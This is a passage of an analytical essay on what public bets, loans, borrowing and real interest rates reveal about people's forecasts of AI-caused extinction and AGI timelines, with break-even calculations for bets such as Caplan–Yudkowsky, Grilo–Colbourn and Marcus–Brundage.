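If his alternative were to invest at 5%, as Grilo does, m would be 1.2 and he would break even at 40%. Grilo correspondingly needs a 60% chance of repayment. The same adjustment makes a large difference to the 2017 bet because the wait is much longer.

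| Bet | Years to repayment | Interest after inflation | Break-even p if money is worth the same at both dates | Break-even p if money can earn 5% after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 | 5.5% | 50% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 3.67 | 21% | 50% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | Under 4 | At least 19% | 50% | About 40% |

Someone who took Yudkowsky's side and invested the $100 at 5% would expect to come out ahead even if she thought the chance of extinction by 2030 was only 7%. Caplan described the bet as mainly about whether real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

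Colbourn put m well above 1.2. He said that money for PauseAI now was worth far more than twice as much money in 2028, which makes m greater than 2, so by his own valuation the bet would be good even if p were zero. He also expected his high-risk investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, to return more than 200% over the period if humanity survived. That expected return would also have justified taking €10,000 at 21% interest, even without any fear of AI. His acceptance therefore doesn't show that he put the probability of doom at 50%. It may still be evidence about his timeline, because the case for funding a campaign against AGI now rather than later is strongest if the decisive years are close.

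### A loan would have been cheaper

When Caplan announced the 2017 bet, the economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage either if the world ends. He suggested that the bet put two prominent intellectuals on record with their predictions, and that without that it was "really just a loan".

The blog post *Loans are bets on doom* shows that an optimist who pays $100 today for $200 in ten years has made a loan at 7.18% a year, with all the interest due at the end. Banks already sell a similar product, the balloon loan, on which the borrower repays most or all of the principal in one final payment. The post counts such a loan as a bet on abundance as well as on catastrophe.

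Yudkowsky encountered this objection years before he bet with Caplan. He had proposed a market in which people who expected an early apocalypse would receive gold each year until their predicted date, then pay back more each year. The economist Robin Hanson replied that the prices in such a market would reproduce interest rates, which mix beliefs about the future with ordinary impatience. In the discussion under *Betting on bad futures*, a post about Jones's proposal, Yudkowsky conceded that the objection looked close to decisive and that he should have just said "Oops".

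Zach Stein-Perlman criticised Colbourn's bet in the comments under Grilo's announcement. He argued that Colbourn could do strictly better by borrowing €10,000, giving it to PauseAI and repaying about €15,000 in four years. Like Grilo, a lender would collect nothing after extinction. At 10% interest, a loan of €10,000 grows to about €14,200 over the 3.67 years of the bet.

| Chance that the world ends before repayment | Expected repayment under the bet | Expected repayment under a 10% loan |
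|---|---|---|
| 0% | €20,000 | €14,200 |
| 25% | €15,000 | €10,650 |
| 50% | €10,000 | €7,100 |
| 90% | €2,000 | €1,420 |

The loan is cheaper in every row, and the two would cost the same only to someone certain of doom. This holds however much Colbourn values getting the money early, because PauseAI receives €10,000 in 2024 either way. Inflation makes the bet worse, because Colbourn's debt to Grilo rises with prices and an ordinary loan does not. At 3% inflation he would owe about €22,300. A person who can borrow at 10% should therefore choose a loan over Grilo's terms whether she thinks doom is 1% or 99% likely, so we can't infer her estimate from her refusal to bet.

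Stein-Perlman added that Colbourn could have given PauseAI €10,000 of his own money. If Colbourn could not afford to, Grilo had reason to worry that he would not have €20,000 in 2028. Stein-Perlman also thought that people who bet on doom confuse the size of their bank balance with the amount they get to spend. If someone with $50,000 in savings banks an optimist's $100 and the world ends, she dies with $50,100 and has gained nothing from the bet. She benefits only if the bet leads her to spend money she would otherwise have kept.

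Colbourn replied that the banks would not lend to him. His income was small and irregular, mostly from letting a property, and he had already failed to get a mortgage despite his assets. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but he had no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15% for five years, and he might lose the collateral. Another suggestion was to sell his investments, put half the proceeds into a fund that uses borrowed money to double its exposure, and spend the other half. He objected that a 50% fall in the market could wipe him out.

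These replies answer only part of the criticism. Even at 15%, Colbourn would owe about €16,700 in January 2028, well below €20,000. But a crypto-backed loan ties up assets worth more than the loan, and the borrower can lose them if their price falls, long before he expects the world to end or the loan to come due. Grilo asked for no collateral. For someone with Colbourn's assets and income, 21% for an unsecured loan is expensive but not absurd.

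He also wanted people who were sure that AI posed no near-term danger to back that view with money, and he wanted to do the same to show how seriously he took the danger. He agreed with readers who said this was his main motivation. A bank loan would have paid for the donation, but it wouldn't have drawn anyone's attention.

Grilo answered Stein-Perlman differently. He said a pessimist should take any loans with better terms than the bet until the next loan is as expensive as the bet, and then take both. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of doom before repayment, and values money equally at both dates, should accept any real interest rate up to 21%. At a 90% chance of doom, the limit is about 87%, so she should use up her cheaper credit and still accept Grilo's bet. At 10%, the limit is about 3%, which rules out the bet and most ordinary loans. On this view, turning down the bet can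 be evidence of someone's beliefs, but only if she has already borrowed as much as she can at lower rates.

The bet can therefore be evidence of a high p(doom) only if the pessimist has no cheaper credit left and no savings she is willing to use, or if she values the publicity. If she values the publicity, it is hard to tell how much of her willingness to bet comes from her forecast.

### Getting the money back

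Jones thought a pessimist's main difficulty would be persuading anyone to trust him. He suggested that the pessimist promise $2 in twelve years for each $1 received today if he offered collateral (5.9% a year), or perhaps $4 if he didn't (12.2% a year).

But collateral can defeat the purpose of the bet. A pessimist who sets aside €20,000 as security to receive €10,000 could have just spent the €20,000. The pseudonymous writer gwern noted in an Econlib comment that using a house as collateral avoids this problem, because the owner can live in it while spending the money borrowed against it. He thought ordinary long-term debt was probably better than a special contract, since the market for it is so large.

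Without collateral, a pessimist's sincere belief that the world will end makes him a credit risk. A reader of *Betting on bad futures* remarked that believing the world will end next year is evidence that a person shouldn't be trusted with a loan. An optimist who checks that the pessimist has enough savings to repay is also checking that he hasn't fully acted on his forecast. Commenting on the 2017 announcement, a reader named Sam expected Yudkowsky's credit risk to be tied to his devotion to the idea of AI catastrophe. Another commenter, Ted Sanders, thought the bet's value depended mostly on whether both men or their estates would remember it in 2030 and bother to settle.

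The risk of deliberate default also came up under Grilo's post. One reader argued that if the world is almost certainly doomed and money might help to save it, it is rational to spend everything now and deal with the reputational damage in the unlikely event of survival. He concluded that nobody should accept such a bet with him in good faith. Colbourn put the chance of doom at "maybe 60%" and said he would reject this reasoning even at 90%, because people "burning the commons for short term gain" had created the danger. Grilo said Colbourn's altruistic motive made him more confident of being repaid.

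Colbourn was willing to bet much larger sums, up to $250,000, and looked for ways to guarantee payment. He considered offering his rental house as collateral, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that the contract would not be enforceable. Using an escrow agent would tie up his funds and require both sides to trust the agent. A smart contract, a program that holds cryptocurrency and releases it automatically, would need to hold far more than the debt in case prices crashed. He would have preferred to stake his public reputation, but he accepted that he could not expect strangers to take his word.

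In March 2025 a donor tried to make the promise easier to enforce by writing it as a gift. In *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, bruce (2025) reports giving $5,000 to PauseAI US. In exchange, Colbourn promised to pay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, if more than a billion biological humans are alive at each date. Under this wording Colbourn would also keep the money after a catastrophe that killed most people but not everyone. If the chance of such a catastrophe is the same at both dates, he breaks even at 33%, compared with 50% in his bet with Grilo. But because he has to pay sooner, the implied interest is again about 21% a year. bruce warned that the template did not guarantee that a court would enforce the promise.

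### Small stakes and a large audience

Losing the 2017 bet would cost Yudkowsky $100 after inflation over 13 years, or less than $8 a year. Silas Barta, commenting under Caplan's announcement, mocked the idea that people could show they were sincere about the most important issues of the day by betting sums that were trivial compared with their income.

The best-known example of an AI pessimist betting on doom began as a joke about luck. In the same comments, posted within hours of the bet's announcement, Yudkowsky explained that in 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against the Go program AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump becoming president. Caplan, meanwhile, kept winning his bets. Yudkowsky therefore asked, as a joke, whether he could exploit Caplan's good luck and his own bad luck by betting that the world would end. He emphasised that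 the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He allowed that people might draw some conclusion from his choice of date, because survival to 2030 had felt like the most he could reasonably ask for.

A commenter called entirelyuseless described an older bet with Yudkowsky at much longer odds. He said he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that does not share human values and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky would break even on average if that combination had a 1% chance of happening. Yudkowsky owes nothing as long as nobody builds such a system, so the bet is mainly about how dangerous it would be and is weak evidence of when he expects it.

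Colbourn's stakes were larger. He spent nearly a year offering a similar bet, for up to $250,000, on the social network X before he agreed terms with Grilo. One person accepted, for about $30. Colbourn's offer is a counterexample to sceptics' complaint that pessimists refuse to bet. It may have had few takers because few people saw it, and those who did had good reason to doubt that they could collect. Grilo learned of it only about two months before he announced the bet. After the announcement, several readers offered to bet between $100 and $10,000, and one was willing to bet up to six figures.

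Many of these volunteers belonged to the same movement as Colbourn and shared some of his concerns. He would have preferred to bet against an effective accelerationist (someone who wants AI to develop faster), because a bet with people who are "basically on your side" is a poor signal. Caplan, who scoffs at the idea of AI-driven extinction, was closer to the opponent Colbourn wanted. But Caplan's $250 was a thousandth of the largest sum Colbourn had offered to bet.

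One of Grilo's readers objected to Colbourn's interest in signalling. The reader thought it slightly bad for people to present a public bet as a statement of their beliefs when they expect to lose money on it and hope the publicity for their cause will make up for the loss. Another reader agreed that this makes bets a worse guide to what people really think. Colbourn replied that he did not expect to lose money, since he saw a 50% chance of never having to repay and expected his investments to more than double in the meantime.

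That reply defends the bet as a financial decision but doesn't answer the complaint. If the alternative was a loan at 10%, taking Grilo's €10,000 cost Colbourn an extra €5,800, payable only if the world survives. In return, he avoided putting up collateral and got dozens of people arguing about AI risk under his name. A campaigner might think this was worth €5,800 whether they privately put the chance of extinction by 2028 at 5% or 50%.

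## Bets on AI milestones and economic growth

Colbourn's bet was weak evidence of his forecast because it amounted to an expensive loan. In a milestone bet, two people choose a measurable event short of catastrophe, such as a test score or a growth rate, and the loser pays when the event happens or the deadline passes. Both sides expect to be alive to collect, so the pessimist doesn't need the money up front. The bet therefore involves no loan, and no bank offers the same deal at a better rate. Some milestones should also arrive well before AGI, so the bet can settle while people still have time to change their plans.

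However, a bet on a milestone is evidence of someone's AGI timeline only if the milestone is closely tied to AGI. Someone may expect AGI in 2029 but think its effects on the economy will take another decade to appear, or expect AI to win every mathematics competition long before it can do most people's jobs.

### Caplan and Karnofsky on the world economy

Caplan has also bet against Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but is unsure whether the change will be good or bad. Karnofsky therefore wins $5,000 if inflation-adjusted world output reaches four times its 2024 level or falls to half of it in any year through 2044. Otherwise he pays $1,000. Both sums rise with consumer prices.

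Output would have to grow by about 7.2% a year to quadruple in twenty years. At 3% a year it would reach only 1.8 times its 2024 level. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost this bet in every previous twenty-year period.

If p is his probability that output passes either threshold, and a dollar is worth the same to him in every outcome, he gains from the bet when

p × $5,000 > (1 − p) × $1,000,

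which means that p is above one in six, or about 17%. Someone at 20% and someone at 95% would both accept. The terms don't mention AI either, so a nuclear war that halved world output would also win Karnofsky the money.

The one-in-six figure changes if dollars are worth different amounts in different futures. Suppose fourfold growth leaves Karnofsky twice as rich as he would otherwise have been, and each extra dollar is then worth half as much to him. He then needs a 29% chance of winning to break even. If a collapse instead leaves him with a third of what he would have had, and each extra dollar is worth three times as much to him, he needs only 6%. So his acceptance of the bet is consistent with quite different forecasts, depending on whether he expects growth or collapse.

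Extinction doesn't count as a win for either side. If Caplan or Karnofsky dies or becomes incapacitated before the bet resolves, nobody pays, although a backup judge still names a winner. This clause slightly favours Karnofsky, because he can collect in any year, while Caplan can collect only if both men survive to the end of 2044.

Caplan judges the bet, which he notes makes him "the judge in my own case". To balance this, Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it merely plausible that output passed a threshold. Caplan also promises to count production that official statistics might miss, such as AI systems building things in space for their own purposes.

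### A year of 15% growth

A much larger growth bet followed in August 2026. The economist Benjamin Moll proposed it on X, and the two sides settled the terms within about two days. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records that the philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, while Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each against a total of $200,000 from Andrew Ho. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. The bet uses the earlier peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count.

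The odds are four to one, so the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%. This figure depends less than Karnofsky's on how people value money after AGI, because the bet settles as soon as a qualifying quarter appears in the official data. If the winners are only 15% richer by then, and a dollar is worth proportionally less to them, the break-even probability rises to about 22%.

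MacAskill's case is less simple because Moll will pay any winnings to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks. By the time the economy is growing at 15% a year, the most important decisions about AI safety may already have been made. If MacAskill thinks a donation at that point would do half as much good per dollar as the money he is risking, he needs a 33% chance of winning to break even.

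To infer his timeline from the bet, an observer would also have to ask him how likely AGI is to produce such a year before the deadline if it arrives by 2033. Suppose he says 40%, and thinks nothing else could produce one. He then has to put the chance of AGI by 2033 at 50% or more (0.2 / 0.4) to reach the bet's break-even probability of 20%.

### Bets on what AI can do

Tests of AI capability usually resolve sooner than growth figures. In April 2022 a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, gave a more than 30% chance that AI was three to seven years from extremely dangerous capabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, replied that this was strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000. They listed several milestones and predicted that no more than one would happen in time. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay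 win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a prediction-market page, the milestones included:

- over 80% on every task in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge;
- over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems;
- a training run on hardware worth $1 billion.

Two people accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's bet. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500 on a deadline of January 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 on a deadline of January 2030. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December. In an explanation quoted on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett said that his timelines had been too long and that he had not thought carefully about the milestones. Past trends already implied that he would lose unless progress slowed.

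Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet when he made it. The odds were three to one in his favour, so he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. After MATH scores jumped suddenly in mid-2022, he concluded mainly that MATH was easier than people had thought, and he moved his median date for AGI by only a few years. He later bet against Caplan on whether an AI could pass Caplan's exams by 2029, and in early 2025 forecasters gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning.

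AI safety researchers also bet against each other. Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance at 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as 16%. They staked "epistemic credit" instead of money. A gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, doubling the weight of his opinion relative to Christiano's, because he thought that outcome twice as likely as Christiano did. A failure would earn Christiano only an eighth of a bit, because he thought it 1.1 times as likely as Yudkowsky did (0.92 / 0.84).

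In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level IMO result under exam conditions (*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*). A commenter under the original post later reported that Christiano had confirmed Yudkowsky's win. Christiano had written in advance that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. But Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medal revealed little about progress, because the five problems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do and the sixth was far beyond any system. With a different set of problems, the same systems might have missed the gold.

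Gary Marcus, a scientist known for his scepticism about current AI, made a bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, such as following the plot of a new film. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Three of the tasks require Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays or Nobel-calibre science, and AI must do at least one of these three for Brundage to win.

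On those terms, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even, the highest of any of these bets. Marcus needs only 9%, so the announcement warns readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

Both men have also pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the bet decides only who chooses the charities. If Brundage thinks Marcus's charity would do 90% as much good as his own, losing would be equivalent to donating $2,000 less to his own charity. He would then have much less at risk than $20,000 suggests, though the 91% still holds because a win would be worth proportionately less too.

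| Side expecting faster AI | Side doubting it | Chance the first side needs to break even | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, $1,000 | Caplan, $5,000 | 17% | Runs to the end of 2044 |
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen, $60,000 | Moll and Ho, $240,000 | 20% | Runs to the end of 2033 |
| Tomás B., $500 | Barnett and Besiroglu, $500 | 50% | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
| Helm-Burger, $1,500 | Barnett and Besiroglu, $500 | 75% | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
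| Brundage, $20,000 | Marcus, $2,000 | 91% | Runs to the end of 2027 |
| Yudkowsky, no money | Christiano, no money | None | Yudkowsky won in 2025 |

### When a short timeline predicts nothing unusual

Daniel Kokotajlo is one of the best-known forecasters of early AGI, and Kokotajlo and Alexander's *AI 2027* describes superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo once gave 2031 as his median date for humanity using a thousand times as much energy as in 2023. Grilo tried to turn this into a bet that would resolve sooner. Assuming a constant growth rate, he calculated that energy use should be about 32 times the 2023 level by 2027, and he offered a €10,000 bet at even odds on whether it would reach that level.

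Kokotajlo replied that he had never expected steady growth. He expected AGI around 2027, superintelligence within a year of that, and a self-replicating robot economy within about three more years. His median forecast for energy use in 2027 was the same as Grilo's, so they had nothing to bet on.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had met the same difficulty when they looked for other bets. Yudkowsky thinks that AI could transform the world suddenly, and he doubted that the world economy would double in any four-year period before the world ended. Christiano thought such a doubling more likely and was willing to bet on it, but he saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending. Someone who expects a sudden jump may agree with sceptics about every figure until just before the jump, whereas people who expect gradual change can offer bets on every stage of it. A sincere believer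 in a sudden jump therefore has a good reason to have few milestone bets, but sceptics also have few chances to prove the believer wrong.

Grilo also offered Kokotajlo a bet at even odds on superintelligence arriving by the end of 2028, slightly later than the median date Grilo attributed to him. Kokotajlo declined because he valued money before AGI more than money after it. If money is worth half as much to him after superintelligence, he needs a 67% chance of winning to break even, but his chance is only a little over 50% if his median is just before the deadline. He said he had already made several bets, worth about $1,000 in total, in which he took the money first and would repay it if AGI did not arrive. He did not think these bets were financially rational and had made them only to prove he was serious.

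### Whether bets reveal beliefs

In *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (Marginal Revolution, 2012), the economist Alex Tabarrok defended betting as a check on loose talk. The forecaster Nate Silver had offered to bet a critic that Barack Obama would win re-election, and an editor at the New York Times objected that this made Silver look partisan. Tabarrok answered that Silver should be willing to take either side at the odds his model implied. He suggested that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary on a randomly chosen side and tell him which only after the election. Silver would then care about being accurate but not about who won. Tabarrok argued that a willingness to bet signals honest belief because betting costs a bluffer more than it costs someone who knows the subject.

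Few bets on AI meet Tabarrok's standard, because each party has taken one side and nobody has asked them to take the other. Someone who offered to take either side of a bet on 15% growth, at odds of four to one against, would show that her probability of such growth was near 20%, while taking only the fast-growth side shows just that it is above 20%.

The economics blogger Noah Smith replied to Tabarrok in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013). Smith had bet the economist Brad DeLong, at 50 to 1, that US inflation would exceed 5% by July 2015. Anyone who knew only of that bet would conclude that he put the chance above 2%. But he had also taken the opposite side with Patrick Chovanec at 25 to 1. Across both bets, he would win 50 pizza dinners and lose 25 if inflation exceeded 5%, and break even otherwise. His aims were to publicise how low inflation was, eat pizza and write about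 the bets.

In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013), Tabarrok conceded that Smith's pair of bets revealed nothing, but thought the case unusual because most bets concern something that nobody can trade elsewhere, so the bettor can't offset them. He also said that small bets change what people say, because agreeing on terms forces them to be precise. Barnett's experience supports this, since Barnett looked at the MATH problems properly only after he had bet on them.

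Cowen took Smith's side in the same debate. He compared small personal bets to cheering for a sports team, since the winner gains mostly pride. He wrote that people's real views show in whom they married, how much they spend and how they use their time. In his reply, *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, Caplan challenged Cowen and Smith to infer a random person's beliefs from that person's investments.

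Smith's objection applies to some bets on AI. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt, a critic of AI companies, stands to win $25,000 from a trader named Marcus (not Gary Marcus) if the market crashes. Remmelt calls the bet a hedge and plans to spend any winnings on organising resistance to the weakened companies. The two also disagree about the chance of a crash, which Remmelt puts at about 25% and Marcus at about 4%. Both men stated these probabilities, which the stakes alone would not have revealed.

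### What a refusal shows

Caplan says in Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* that refusing to bet at all shows that "deep down, you know that you don't know what you're talking ...". Scott Sumner, who had earlier questioned Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky, explained on Econlib in December 2024 why he never bets on his blog posts. Small sums don't interest him, strangers may not pay, and a large bet would put his wife's money at risk too. Before the 2024 election he gave Donald Trump a 75% chance of winning, above the 60% to 65% he recalled seeing in the betting markets. He could have backed Trump at favourable odds, but setting up an account was too much trouble.

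People who doubt that AGI is near give similar reasons for hesitating to bet. One forum writer put the chance of AGI within a decade far below 0.05%. When another reader asked whether he would bet on it, he said he gladly would in principle, but he asked whether such bets were legal and how he could make the loser pay. He also worried about bad judging. If a judge has a 2% chance of making a mistake, equally likely to favour either side, a sceptic who puts the chance of AGI at 0.05% has about a 1.05% chance of losing. That is 21 times what his forecast implies, so he should offer odds of about 94 to 1 instead of 1,999 to 1.

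Vague definitions make such mistakes more likely. A comment under *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* warns against betting on the definition of AGI used by the forecasting site Metaculus, because a system that is clearly not generally intelligent might meet all its conditions, or the question might be too ambiguous to resolve.

Most people decline bets on AI milestones whether or not they are sincere about their stated timelines, so a refusal barely changes the odds that someone is sincere. Suppose 95% of people who are sincere and 98% of people who are not turn down a bet. A refusal would then lower an observer's confidence that someone is sincere from 50% to 49% (a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.98, or about 0.97). An acceptance would raise it from 50% to 71% (a ratio of 0.05 / 0.02, or 2.5).

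The few people who bet are also unlikely to be typical, because they have spare money, like arguing in public and have found an opponent whose odds suit them. Sumner says that Caplan won almost all of several dozen bets, but that many were lopsided because his opponents held foolish positions. Caplan's record therefore reflects his choice of opponents as well as his judgement, and those opponents are a poor sample of the people who disagree with him.

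Bets that require a deposit exclude still more people. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, analysed a platform that holds both stakes until the bet ends and requires even odds. He assumed that the platform's fund earns 3% a year and shares earn 7%. Betting then beats investing only if

2 × p × 1.03^t > 1.07^t,

where p is the chance of winning and t is the number of years. The bettor needs to be 54% sure for a two-year bet, 73% for ten years and 99% for eighteen. Helm-Burger's bet would have had a similar problem if he had set the money aside. He risked $1,500 to win $500, a return of about 3.8% a year if it ran to 2030, so he might have done better in shares even if he was certain to win. On a handshake bet he could keep his money invested. The MacAskill bet likewise requires no deposit, and the parties rely on one another's reputations.

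The size of a stake means little unless we know the bettor's wealth. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over his optimism about AGI. Two years later, Marcus announced in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor had raised a similar offer to $10 million. Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025, but he is not known to have accepted either offer. To someone worth $200 billion, $10 million is like $5 to someone worth $100,000, so he had little reason to fear losing the money or to care about winning it.

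Public forecasters usually have more to lose in reputation than in money. In *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?*, Kokotajlo, posting as kokotajlod (2020), suggested paying someone with longer timelines immediately. In exchange, that person would promise to publicly admit he had been right and give him a platform if they later came to share his view. He would then gain credibility before AGI arrived, when he thought it would be most useful.

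Someone who doesn't believe their own stated timeline would also find a public bet attractive, because betting on AGI by 2030 may bring them attention, readers and speaking invitations for years before they have to pay.

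## Borrowing, spending down and investing

A researcher who quietly borrowed because she expected the world to end would give better evidence of her beliefs than one who made a public bet, since a public bet can also attract readers and speaking invitations. Caplan wrote that he had never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively. A reader agreed that massive borrowing makes sense for pessimists and wondered why they weren't also betting Caplan far larger sums. But Caplan's remark covers only people he has met, and few of them would volunteer the size of their debts to an economist who dismisses their fears.

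### How much a pessimist should borrow

Without collateral, a researcher can borrow only what a lender thinks her income will support, and she pays more for it than a homeowner pays on a mortgage. Assume she can get an unsecured loan at 12% a year while prices rise by 3%. If she repays everything after five years, each dollar she borrows will cost her, in today's money,

(1.12 / 1.03)^5 ≈ $1.52.

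She lives on $100,000 a year, and her salary keeps pace with prices. She would spend the loan this year and repay it from her income in the fifth. As in the earlier example of the researcher with company shares, an extra dollar is worth less to her the more she already has, in inverse proportion. If p is the chance of a catastrophe before the loan falls due, the sensible loan B satisfies

1 / (100,000 + B) = (1 − p) × 1.52 / (100,000 − 1.52 × B).

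The left side is the value to her of one more dollar now, and the right side is the expected cost of paying it back.

| Chance of catastrophe within five years | Sensible loan | Repayment if the world survives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Nothing | Nothing |
| 50% | $10,500 | $16,000 |
| 70% | $27,500 | $41,800 |
| 90% | $50,700 | $77,100 |

She should borrow nothing until p passes 34%, and only about a tenth of a year's income at 50%. She could borrow somewhat more if she spread the spending and repayments over several years, but the pattern would be the same. Bloom's professor is the exception, because a 99% chance of extinction within ten years works out to 90% within five. He should borrow half a year's income and accept that, if he is wrong, he will have to live on $22,900 in the fifth year.

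Ordinary consumer loans suit a pessimist less well than this one, because the repayments start in the first month. If she faces a steady monthly risk that adds up to a 50% chance of catastrophe over a five-year loan, she can expect to make 72% of her payments, or 89% if the risk adds up to 20%.

Whether she should borrow also depends on what she expects if there is no catastrophe. Suppose the researcher who puts catastrophe at 50% also sees a 10% chance of surviving but losing her job to AGI and living on $30,000 a year. Then borrowing even one dollar would do her more harm than good on average, so she should stay out of debt. Caplan's "obviously" holds for someone who is nearly sure of doom, or nearly sure that the outcome will be either doom or abundance, but not for someone who thinks unemployment is a serious possibility.

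A person with savings would do better to spend them before borrowing. If her investments would have earned 5% a year after inflation, each dollar she spends now leaves her with $1.28 less in five years. On the same assumptions, she should start spending her savings once she puts the chance of catastrophe at 22%. Spending savings is therefore a more sensitive test of belief than borrowing, although outsiders are even less likely to see it.

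Researchers have made public only a few small examples, mainly the bets in which Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky received the money up front. Colbourn's bets were much larger, but he is a campaigner, not a researcher. If a researcher repaid a student loan as slowly as the lender allowed, there would be no public record of it, and many people with no opinion about AI do the same.

### What interest rates imply about investors

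If enough people expected either catastrophe or abundance, their attempts to borrow and spend would push up interest rates for everyone. In 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish turned this into a test of AI timelines. They start from a standard equation in economics, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σ × g.

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate people expect. ρ measures how heavily they discount the future, including for the chance that they will be dead, and σ measures how much they want to keep their spending even over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%.

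Because nobody is certain of 30% growth, one version of the model uses probabilities. Transformative AI may arrive in any given year. If it does, there is a 15% chance that it kills everyone and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year. With no prospect of such AI, the model's 30-year real interest rate is 2.8%. Earlier arrival adds to that figure as follows.

| Chance of transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
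|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual 30-year rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, lower than the model predicts even with no AI. Chow and colleagues attributed the gap to the model's simplicity and relied on the differences between scenarios. Real rates in their data had never passed 5%, so they concluded that markets were decisively rejecting timelines of ten years or less. The test is informative about timelines but very little about p(doom), because raising the chance that transformative AI is lethal from zero to 100% moves the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

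Their evidence that interest rates track expected growth is reasonable for normal times. The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), reports that higher real rates in four countries were followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years, and that forecasters' surveys covering 89 countries gave similar results. The data points overlap, though, and none of those countries had anything like 30% growth. For extinction, they had to rely on evidence about individuals, such as people in Malawi who saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

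Real rates have risen a good deal since 2022. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds closed at 2.87% in mid-July, the highest since the government brought the bond back in 2010 (Richter, 2026, *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*). By 23 November it was 3.19%, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). On 19 November the Treasury sold ten-year inflation-protected bonds at 2.903%, the highest auction yield for that maturity since July 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026).

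Richter blames the rise of about 1.6 points since the end of 2022 on fear of inflation and heavy government borrowing, and the German reports point to expected rate rises by the Federal Reserve. If AI explained the whole rise, the model would imply that investors now put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 between 20% and 45%. The rise is far below the 6.5 points that the model associates with an even chance of transformative AI within ten years.

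Investors' reactions to AI news don't suggest a growing belief that transformative AI is near, either. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bond yields around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when leading laboratories released major models. If each release had persuaded investors that explosive growth or extinction was closer, yields should have risen. On average they fell by more than 0.12 percentage points and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. In a simple model, that fall means that with each release investors lowered their estimate of the yearly probability of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.13 percentage points, lowered their growth expectations, or did some of both. Bond prices can't be used to separate extinction from unlimited abundance. Yields also started to fall before the releases, perhaps because outside experts had early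 access or because something else was moving them.

### Why low rates may be weak evidence

Economists disagree about whether AGI would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University. In Maresca's model, AI automates most labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls close to zero. This could happen if people who expect to lose their wages rush to buy safe assets, driving yields down. Chow and colleagues themselves accept that disasters short of extinction are thought to lower real rates for similar reasons.

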